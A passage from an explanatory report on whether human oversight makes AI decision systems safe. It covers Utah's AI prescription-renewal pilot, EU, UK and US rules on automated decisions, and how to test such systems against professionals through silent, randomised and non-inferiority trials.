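The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Doctronic's list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous for people with failing kidneys. A patient's kidney function may have declined since her last appointment without her knowing. If she truthfully tells the chatbot that she feels well and nothing has changed, the AI could recommend renewal, a physician could read the conversation and approve it, and the case would count as a success. The system is supposed to ask whether she has had the recommended tests, but she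 may have had them without knowing the results.

Jaiswal and colleagues note in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials don't show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their objection: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A second physician who reads the same conversation can't solve this problem either.

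The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responds in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals aren't much better informed. It points to covering clinicians who approve queues of refill requests with limited review, and to telehealth doctors who renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

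This is a fair point, since a professional standard should reflect normal working conditions. But the office acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so its defence depends on a comparison that nobody has measured. It also acknowledges that missing information matters most in treating long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers.

The memorandum is less convincing about the drug list. The office writes that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic. The same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results to renew three drugs that prevent blood clots, and asking more questions about bleeding before each refill. It also proposes removing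 flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

For medical records in general, the office chose a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and would record the reason if they declined. This preserves access for people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cites, but reviewers lack full records for patients who decline.

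### How much 250 cases can prove

Even with perfect reviewers and full records, 250 cases is a small sample. If the reviewers had found all 250 decisions sound, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of unsound decisions at 1.2%, or at 2.4% if they noticed only half of the unsound ones. The actual results were worse, with 3% of the recommended renewals accepted by neither physician.

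The sample size also limits how precisely the state can measure agreement. If the AI recommended renewal in 72% of 250 cases, the 91% agreement rate for renewals would come from 180 cases and have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The 69% rate for escalations would come from 70 cases and have a margin of about 11 points.

Results for single drug classes would be far weaker evidence. The agreement sorts its 190 or so drugs into about ten classes. If 250 cases were spread evenly over ten classes, each would have 25, and a class with no errors could still have an error rate of up to 11%. But demand won't be even. If only five of the 250 patients took drugs that prevent clots, the error rate for those drugs could be as high as 45% even if all five renewals were sound. Errors with those drugs are among the most dangerous, so a good overall figure isn't very reassuring.

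If reviewers checked 250 prescriptions in every class, as the press described, and found no errors, the 1.2% limit would apply to each class. This would take about 2,500 reviews in total, which may be why the first phase lasted so long. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

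### The dispute over suspending the pilot

The strongest demand to stop the pilot came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the licensing and conduct of doctors. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on 20 April asking for immediate suspension. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmarking results with the board, but the board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news.

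The board made a clinical argument, warning that patients who keep refilling without assessment could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years", as quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* Smith told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. For example, someone taking a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer, which could bleed dangerously.

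The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot. Because a physician was reviewing every decision, the Utah Department of Commerce considered the programme to be "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a good reason not to suspend the pilot, provided that the physicians catch the dangerous renewals. But it concerns the safety of the AI and the physician together, so it gives no reason to think that the AI would be safe alone.

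The state could also point out that, after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had scored the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This scoring left out any unsound renewal that both the AI and the physician had approved. The office wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

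Those benefits could be substantial. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking her blood-pressure tablets, and a count of unsound renewals wouldn't include her. A fair assessment must also count harm from refused and delayed renewals, which the pilot's early results don't measure.

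Doctronic replied to the board that physicians oversaw every prescription in the first phase and would remain involved throughout. Its page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* also cites a study of 500 patient encounters in which clinicians agreed with the AI's treatment plans 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which covered urgent-care consultations rather than renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so many treatment plans must have counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed.

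Outside doctors and scholars have mostly asked for conditions rather than a ban. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, expressed concern in June and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Mello treated the existing safeguards as meaningful but thought the agreement was unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without going through the original scrutiny again.

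Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, because physicians thought many of its escalations were unnecessary. If the new version approved all of those cases, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The additional approvals would be cases that the tested version had escalated. The company also hopes to add drugs to the list. Results from phase one would not cover the new version or the new drugs.

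In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a flawed playbook for regulation. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet rigorous standards comparable to those for human doctors. In *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), KUER quoted another critic who wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to yield usable long-term information. That objection holds even if no patient has been harmed, because a safe pilot can still produce weak evidence.

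### The figures from October

The most detailed counts come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic summarises them. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

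So at most about a quarter of requests ended in a renewal by the AI. A request can fail because the patient abandons it, the medicine isn't on the list or the system can't read the label. The 72% in May may be higher because it leaves out requests that failed in these ways. A fair account of the service would give the number of requests at each stage.

The 13 renewals are similarly hard to interpret, because they would be about 2% of 600 renewals but only 0.6% of 2,317 requests. The count is also a minimum, since it excludes renewals that only one physician found unsafe and those that both wrongly accepted. Still, two physicians agreeing that a renewal is unsafe is much stronger evidence of an error than one asking for another blood test. The state should examine the drug, the information the AI had and the patient's medical record in all 13 cases.

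Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. When a physician approved a renewal first, the physician contributed to any good outcome. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only harms of which it "becomes aware", and doesn't require it to tell a patient's own doctor about a renewal. A doctor who treats a bleeding ulcer may not realise that an AI renewed the patient's blood thinner, and Doctronic may never hear about the ulcer.

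The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. This removes the problem of reviewers who work for Doctronic, but the volunteers will still need information that the AI didn't collect. They will also need to review some cases on which the AI and the company's physicians agreed.

The wider programme has grown to include pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One of the new systems can issue a patient's first acne prescription, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's agreement was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state granted the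 one extension allowed. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests that the state granted the extension.

### When physicians review less

In phase two, the AI's renewals take effect without a physician's approval, so later hospital visits and complaints are better evidence about the AI's own decisions. But patients are less protected, because a physician who finds an unsound renewal has to contact a patient who may already have started taking the tablets.

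A thousand patients would give a better estimate of common errors than 250, but would probably not include a harm that occurs once in 2,000 renewals. If such a harm occurred, somebody would also have to notice it. Doctronic could contact every patient when the renewed supply runs out and ask about side effects, hospital visits and changes other doctors had made to their treatment.

The monthly 5–10% sample in phase three may be very small. The AI completed fewer than 67 renewals a month on average from January to September. At that rate, physicians would read at most six or seven files a month, or about 80 a year. Even if all 80 were sound, the true error rate could be as high as 3.7%. Renewals may increase once physicians no longer approve each one. However, the state could guarantee a useful sample by setting a minimum number of files instead of a percentage. It could also set a higher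 minimum for riskier drugs, because a simple random sample might include very few of them.

The state told the board that the sample would be random, but the agreement refers only to "a structured sampling approach", which might not support an estimate of the overall error rate. The new benchmarks in phase three are patient satisfaction and speed. Neither measures safety, since a patient could be satisfied with a quick renewal of an unsuitable medicine.

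Doctronic could have gathered much better evidence in phase one at little extra cost, because a physician was already reading every case. The company could have hidden the AI's recommendation in a random half of the cases until the physician had decided. Independent physicians with full medical records could then have reviewed every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If they had found ten unsound renewals among 100 that Doctronic's physicians had approved, the state would have learned that about one in ten apparent successes was a mistake. Publishing the counts by drug class and software version would have shown where the mistakes occurred.

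To show whether patients would do better or worse with their usual clinic, the same independent physicians would also need to review ordinary doctors' renewals, ideally in a trial that compares them directly with the AI's. The two groups of patients would also have to be similar. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that patients self-select into the service in ways the office doesn't yet understand. They may be younger and healthier than most people with prescriptions to renew, which would make the AI's cases easier.

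## What laws and regulators ask for

Utah had to suspend its licensing rules before Doctronic's software could take part in renewing prescriptions. Elsewhere, organisations mostly work under general laws on automated decisions. The main laws in the EU and the UK, and two US state laws on health insurance, all provide for human involvement. None of them requires anyone to compare the software with qualified professionals, so compliance does not prove that an organisation's decisions are good.

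| Rule | Arrangement it requires | Evidence that satisfies it | Closest thing to a quality standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee, in or on the loop | Design documents, instructions, working controls | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers and monitoring by the user | Training records, logs, incident reports | Use that follows the supplier's instructions |
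| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Post-deployment monitoring by the supplier | A monitoring plan and performance data | The accuracy the supplier declares |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence, or a person on request | Proof of that influence, or a working way to contest | None that binds |
| UK data protection law | Much the same | The same, plus a documented test plan | An error tolerance the organisation sets |
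| California and Arizona insurance laws | A clinician in the loop for denials | A record that a qualified clinician decided | In California, periodic review of accuracy |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, including software that decides who gets public benefits or scores people's creditworthiness. The oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them safely and stay aware of automation bias.

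Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, so a supplier can comply with either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not require suppliers to measure how many errors overseers catch.

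Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in non-binding guidance that intervening in every decision is in many cases "not possible or desirable", and that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its verification must be. That is sensible, but a system under full review also needs testing if anyone hopes to remove the reviewers later.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for the organisation using the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it has reason to think normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A benefits office that learns about overpayments from annual tax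 records would need its logs for much longer.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the supplier to collect performance data throughout the system's life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. One of these is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier declares in the instructions. If a supplier declares that its system gets 95% of renewals right, monitoring could confirm that figure year after year even if caseworkers get 98% right. A regulator might still object that 95% isn't appropriate, but the Act doesn't define appropriate accuracy by what professionals achieve.

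These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026, an amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 has no new date of its own, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start on the same later dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and a need for more guidance. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

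Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so an agency that installs benefits software in 2027 and doesn't change its design could have until then to comply.

### GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

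An organisation can therefore involve a person in each decision, or let the software decide under one of the exceptions and usually offer human review on request. Review on request can correct individual errors, but if few people ask for it, as in Michigan, it gives poor evidence about the other decisions.

In its SCHUFA judgment, CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court considered how much a person must contribute to a decision for it not to count as automated. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The clients couldn't have explained the score either, because they didn't have the details. The German court handling her case had found that banks almost always refused consumers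 a loan if their score was too low. The EU court ruled that a score with "a determining role" in granting credit is itself an automated decision.

So a decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it off. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation could support its case with records of the evidence reviewers saw, the time they took and their reasons for overriding the software.

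Decisions can be accurate even when software heavily influences them. If caseworkers accept 97% of the software's drafts, a judge may doubt that they are really deciding, although they might accept so many because the drafts are right. The office could look better in court by overriding more drafts, without making any decision more accurate. The ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, so a court might treat a draft differently if it stays within one agency.

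Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position.

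### Britain's error tolerances

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about it.

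The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. The ICO expects an organisation to write a test plan with a sampling method and size, target accuracy rates and a tolerance for error. The organisation should log each override and the reason for it. Reviewers should have suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. The toolkit also covers mistakes that reviewers introduce, and recommends a way to reopen the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer".

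Its optional measures include "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers contribute something. This is close to a seeded case. Another optional measure is to return to manual review if automated decisions fall below the tolerance.

Of these rules, the toolkit comes closest to calling for a measured error rate, but the organisation sets its own target. A benefits office could choose a tolerance of 5%, measure its system at 4% and meet the target, even though its caseworkers make serious errors in only 2% of cases. The office could instead measure its caseworkers' error rate first and base the tolerance on that. The toolkit doesn't include this step, but it would be an easy way to fit a professional standard into paperwork the regulator already expects.

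### American laws on denying treatment

Some US states instead require that a qualified person make certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care isn't medically necessary. They must first consider the patient's history and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment.

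This means a person must be involved in refusals, while software can still approve requests alone. The difference makes sense because a wrongful denial can harm a patient's health, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes to "maximize accuracy and reliability". But the Act doesn't set an error rate or require a test against physicians who decide without the software.

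A licensed decision-maker may still review very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna disputed the report. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, addresses this more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To check compliance, a regulator would need to know what the director read and for how long, as well as who signed.

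### A poor system with good oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor is more sceptical about oversight than most of these laws. Its 2025 briefing calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a real, positive impact on outcomes. Many arrangements don't meet these criteria because organisations make assumptions the briefing considers too optimistic, such as that a system will hand over unusual cases, that its suggestions won't affect the reviewer's judgement and that the reviewer is free to disagree.

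The last assumption failed in 2020, when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS advises treating a system as if it were deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, although the EDPS briefing contains no legal interpretation.

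In May 2026, the EDPS turned the briefing into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist says that it isn't a formal compliance tool and that human oversight is "not a substitute for sound system design". If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient and it should not go into production until the risks are dealt with.

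That warning is useful, but rare corrections don't show that a system is good. The checklist also gives no threshold for "frequent". A system that escalates a fifth of its cases by design needs people all the time and may be safe. If overrides count against the software, a manager who wants to keep the software has a reason to discourage overrides. The checklist partly guards against this by recommending that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

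Several of its other measures would produce real evidence. Institutions should record how many errors operators detect, inject artificial anomalies where this is safe, limit each operator's workload and have more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions. They should also audit a set share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering different kinds of outcome. An office with 10,000 renewals a month would then audit 1,000 files, enough to estimate a 4% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points if the files are random and the auditors accurate. An office with 200 decisions would audit only 20, too few to estimate the rate that precisely.

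The checklist also recommends periodically testing how operators decide without the system, to prevent blind trust in automation. An office that scored those decisions against a panel's verdicts would learn how accurate its professionals are. If it scored the software on the same cases, it could compare the software's accuracy with theirs, which the laws do not require.

### Green's case against requiring oversight

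In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the scholar Ben Green went further and argued that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
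3. Research suggests that people generally can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore fails to give the protection it promises.
5. It still makes the algorithm look safe, and it lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who oversee it.
6. Oversight rules can therefore legitimise flawed algorithms that would otherwise face harder questions.

The third premise works well as a general warning, but it doesn't always hold. Reviewers in the experiments often missed errors, but they improved results in tasks where people were better than the software. An agency can measure how well its own reviewers perform instead of assuming they are reliable or useless.

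The sixth premise depends on what would happen without the rule. Some agencies might drop a doubtful algorithm, but others might run it without human oversight. Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer to make many fraud findings without human involvement, and later reversed most of them. But it also reversed many findings that had gone to an investigator, so Green could fairly reply that human involvement had made a bad process look respectable.

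Another reply is that oversight has other purposes, even though reviewers miss errors. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) connect oversight to fairness in three ways: it may reduce bias and error, it makes someone answerable for decisions, and it allows for empathy and individual circumstances. Only the first depends directly on the share of errors reviewers catch. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, in part because it has no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

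Accountability matters because software can't be sued or disciplined. If a named official must give reasons for stopping a claimant's payment, the claimant knows whose decision to challenge, even if that official misses as many errors as everyone else. But the wrong person can be held accountable. After the Tempe crash, the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. A caseworker with 54 seconds per file could similarly be blamed for errors caused by a workload he didn't choose.

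Contestability is the ability to dispute a decision with someone who can change it. The claimant whose payroll record was out of date could explain that her job had ended, and a caseworker could accept evidence the software had no field for. Contestability helps even if reviewers rarely spot errors unprompted, because the claimant tells them where to look. It requires a letter she can understand and an official with time to listen, but not a person involved in every decision.

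The argument from dignity is that people shouldn't lose their income or liberty without another person considering their situation. Someone can reasonably want this even if the caseworker is less accurate than the software. However, a person who clicks "approve" without reading the file offers no more consideration than the software. Some claimants may prefer a quick, correct decision to a slow human one, so dignity is a better reason for giving people the right to see a person than for making everyone wait to see one.

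These replies are good reasons to keep people involved, but none of them concerns how often the software is wrong. Green's remedy is compatible with them. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

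## Testing the system directly against professionals

An agency that follows Green's advice has to justify its software to the public, and the best evidence it could offer is a direct comparison with its own staff. It can have the software and the caseworkers decide the same renewals, or divide renewals between them by lottery, and have independent experts judge both by the same rules. (All figures about the benefits office are still invented.)

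### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the system decides real cases as they arrive, but its decisions have no effect. The benefits office could run one like this:

1. Fix the software version, the definition of a serious error and the pass mark, and publish all three.
2. Draw renewals at random as they arrive. The system records a decision on each, which the caseworkers can't see.
3. Caseworkers decide the same renewals under their normal workload, without knowing which files are in the trial. Their decisions take effect.
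4. A panel judges every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which answer came from the software.
5. Compare the two error rates.

The panel can rule for either side in a disagreement, so this design avoids the bias in Utah's 97% figure. It also adds less work than it may seem to, because caseworkers would be deciding these renewals before launch anyway.

A silent trial can reveal problems that a test on old files would miss, such as a data feed that arrives late. But it can't measure effects that depend on someone acting on the system's answers. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about laboratories, where a silent trial can't directly show whether the software saves pathologists time or changes their decisions.

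It also raises an ethical problem, which *Transforming sepsis management* describes for hospitals: the software may find something important that nobody acts on. In the benefits office, a caseworker might wrongly stop a payment that the system would have renewed. A British breast-screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, addressed this problem with an extra review. The human readers decided without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled for more tests, two or three senior readers then reviewed her case. The office could send such disagreements to the panel within days, before the claimant misses her rent. The caseworker's original decision would stay on record, so correcting it wouldn't affect the comparison.

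Readers can tell little from the term "silent trial" alone about how a study was run. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how researchers run them.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns each case at random to the system alone, to a professional alone, or to a professional who sees the system's answer. The decisions take effect, so the trial can measure what happens to people as well as which decisions were right.

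Many trials leave out the system-alone group, which made sense when nobody would have let software decide. According to epocrates, a *JAMA* article from August 2026 said that, on five cognitive tasks, AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors using AI. Only a trial with all three groups can test that directly.

An agency can still learn a good deal where the law forbids the software to decide. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk formula based on the person's age and criminal history.

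Bail has the selective labels problem, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 people, *N* would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Judges without the formula release 750, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 don't. They make 150 wrong releases and give *N* − 600 people cash bail unnecessarily, a total of *N* − 450 errors. Judges with the formula release 740, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 140 don't, so they make *N* − 460 errors. Nobody knows *N*, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out and the judges with the formula make ten fewer errors.

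To assess the formula on its own, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at where it disagreed with the judge. Among cases decided without the formula, the judge released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour was on record. The judge imposed cash bail on another 89 for whom the formula recommended release, and for these the researchers had to work out the best and worst possible results. This gave a range for the formula's performance that was narrow enough to be useful.

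Showing the formula to the judge didn't significantly improve decisions. The formula alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse, but the paper dates from 2024, so we can't infer from it how current models would do. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

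Randomised trials need more safeguards for participants than silent trials do. The office should begin one only after a good silent trial, tell claimants about it, let them opt out and set a limit at which it would stop early. It must also keep the groups apart, since a caseworker who sees the software's answers in the morning may decide differently without them in the afternoon.

After launch, the office can keep testing the system by sending a random 5% of renewals to caseworkers who can't see the system's answer, and recording that answer for comparison. This gives 500 comparisons a month and, at eight minutes a file, takes less than half of one caseworker's time. Some claimants will wait longer for a decision because their files were selected, which is easier to defend if the delay is short and nobody loses money by it.

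### Showing that the system is no worse

No amount of data can prove that two error rates are exactly equal. A *non-inferiority* test instead asks whether the system could plausibly be worse than professionals by more than a margin fixed in advance. For a margin of one percentage point, the two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: the system's serious error rate is at least one point above the professionals'.
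- Alternative: it is less than one point above, equal or lower.

The system passes only if the data rule out the null hypothesis, so a small or inconclusive trial counts as a failure to show non-inferiority.

Choosing the margin means judging how much extra harm is acceptable. A one-point margin means accepting that the system might make up to 100 more serious errors a month, 50% more than the professionals make. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft written for drug trials, expects researchers to justify such a margin by what patients could accept, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. It also warns against setting an arbitrary margin just so that a trial of affordable size can meet it.

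The margin determines how many cases are needed. Suppose the system and the professionals both have a true error rate of 2%, and each decides a separate set of *n* cases. An error rate measured on *n* cases has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 / n, or 0.0196/n. The difference between two such rates has twice that variance, so its standard error is √(0.0392/n).

To pass at the one-sided 5% level, the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors must be below 0.01. A system that was exactly one point worse would then pass only 5% of the time. The office also wants 80% power, meaning that a system equal to the professionals should pass 80% of the time. The measured difference will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero in 80% of trials, so the margin must have room for both:

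0.01 = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.0392/n)

n = 2.487² × 0.0392 / 0.01² ≈ 2,420

The office therefore needs about 2,420 cases for the system and another 2,420 for the professionals. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* uses the same formula. If the professionals then made 48 serious errors, the system would pass with 55, because the upper limit on the difference would be 0.97 points, but it would fail with 56.

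Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

| Change | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 2,420 |
| One-sided 2.5% level, which the European Medicines Agency normally expects | 3,080 |
| Margin of half a point | 9,700 |
| System's true error rate is 1.5% | 950 |
| System's true error rate is 2.5% | 10,900 |

Having the system and the professionals judge the same cases can require far fewer cases than testing them on separate ones. Cases that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their error rates, so the variance in that difference comes almost entirely from cases where exactly one of them is wrong. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a stroke study with this kind of paired design, in which each patient had a ward round by video and another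 in person on the same day.

If the system's and the caseworkers' errors were unrelated, exactly one would be wrong in 3.92% of cases. The office would still need 2,420 cases, but the same ones would serve for both sides, so the total would be half of 4,840. If half of the system's errors fell on files that caseworkers also got wrong, exactly one would be wrong in only 2%:

n = 2.487² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,240

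These formulas treat every case as independent. If a few caseworkers decide most of the files, their habits will affect many cases, so the office will need a larger sample.

Careless measurement makes a bad system more likely to pass. Suppose the system errs in 3.5% of cases and the professionals in 2%, a difference larger than the margin. A panel that notices only half the errors on each side will report 1.75% and 1%, and the gap of 0.75 points will fall within the margin. The European Medicines Agency warns that such insensitivity can invalidate a non-inferiority result, whereas it doesn't make a false claim of superiority more likely.

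Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which 103 clinicians worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the AI and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD. Even if every patient's result were independent, those figures would be consistent with anything from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the AI to 0.8 points more. Someone who could accept an increase of only half a point couldn't treat the trial as proof that the AI was safe enough.

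### The Swedish mammography trial

The best-known randomised trial of AI in screening is MASAI, which began in Sweden in April 2021. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that in the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations.

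Women could opt out, and an ethics authority waived written consent. Radiologists rolled a die before each reading session to assign themselves to a group. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked that the AI group's detection rate was above the safety minimum of three cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and the AI group had 44% fewer readings.

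The main measure was *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings after a woman has had a clear result. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some might never have caused harm. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than under standard reading, weighing that risk against the work saved.

The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Of the 105,934 women randomised, the analysis left out 19:

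| | Radiologists with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. An 18% increase is below the 20% limit, so the AI group passed. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes increases as well as reductions, but the share of cancers found at screening did improve by a statistically significant amount.

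The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement Sweden tested, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. It can't show how many cancers the software would have missed without radiologists, so it doesn't validate AI reading alone. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which is different from replacing them.

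The benefits office would also need a large sample to test a 20% margin. With a 2% error rate, that margin is 0.4 percentage points, which would take about 15,100 cases in each group.

### An AI reading mammograms alone

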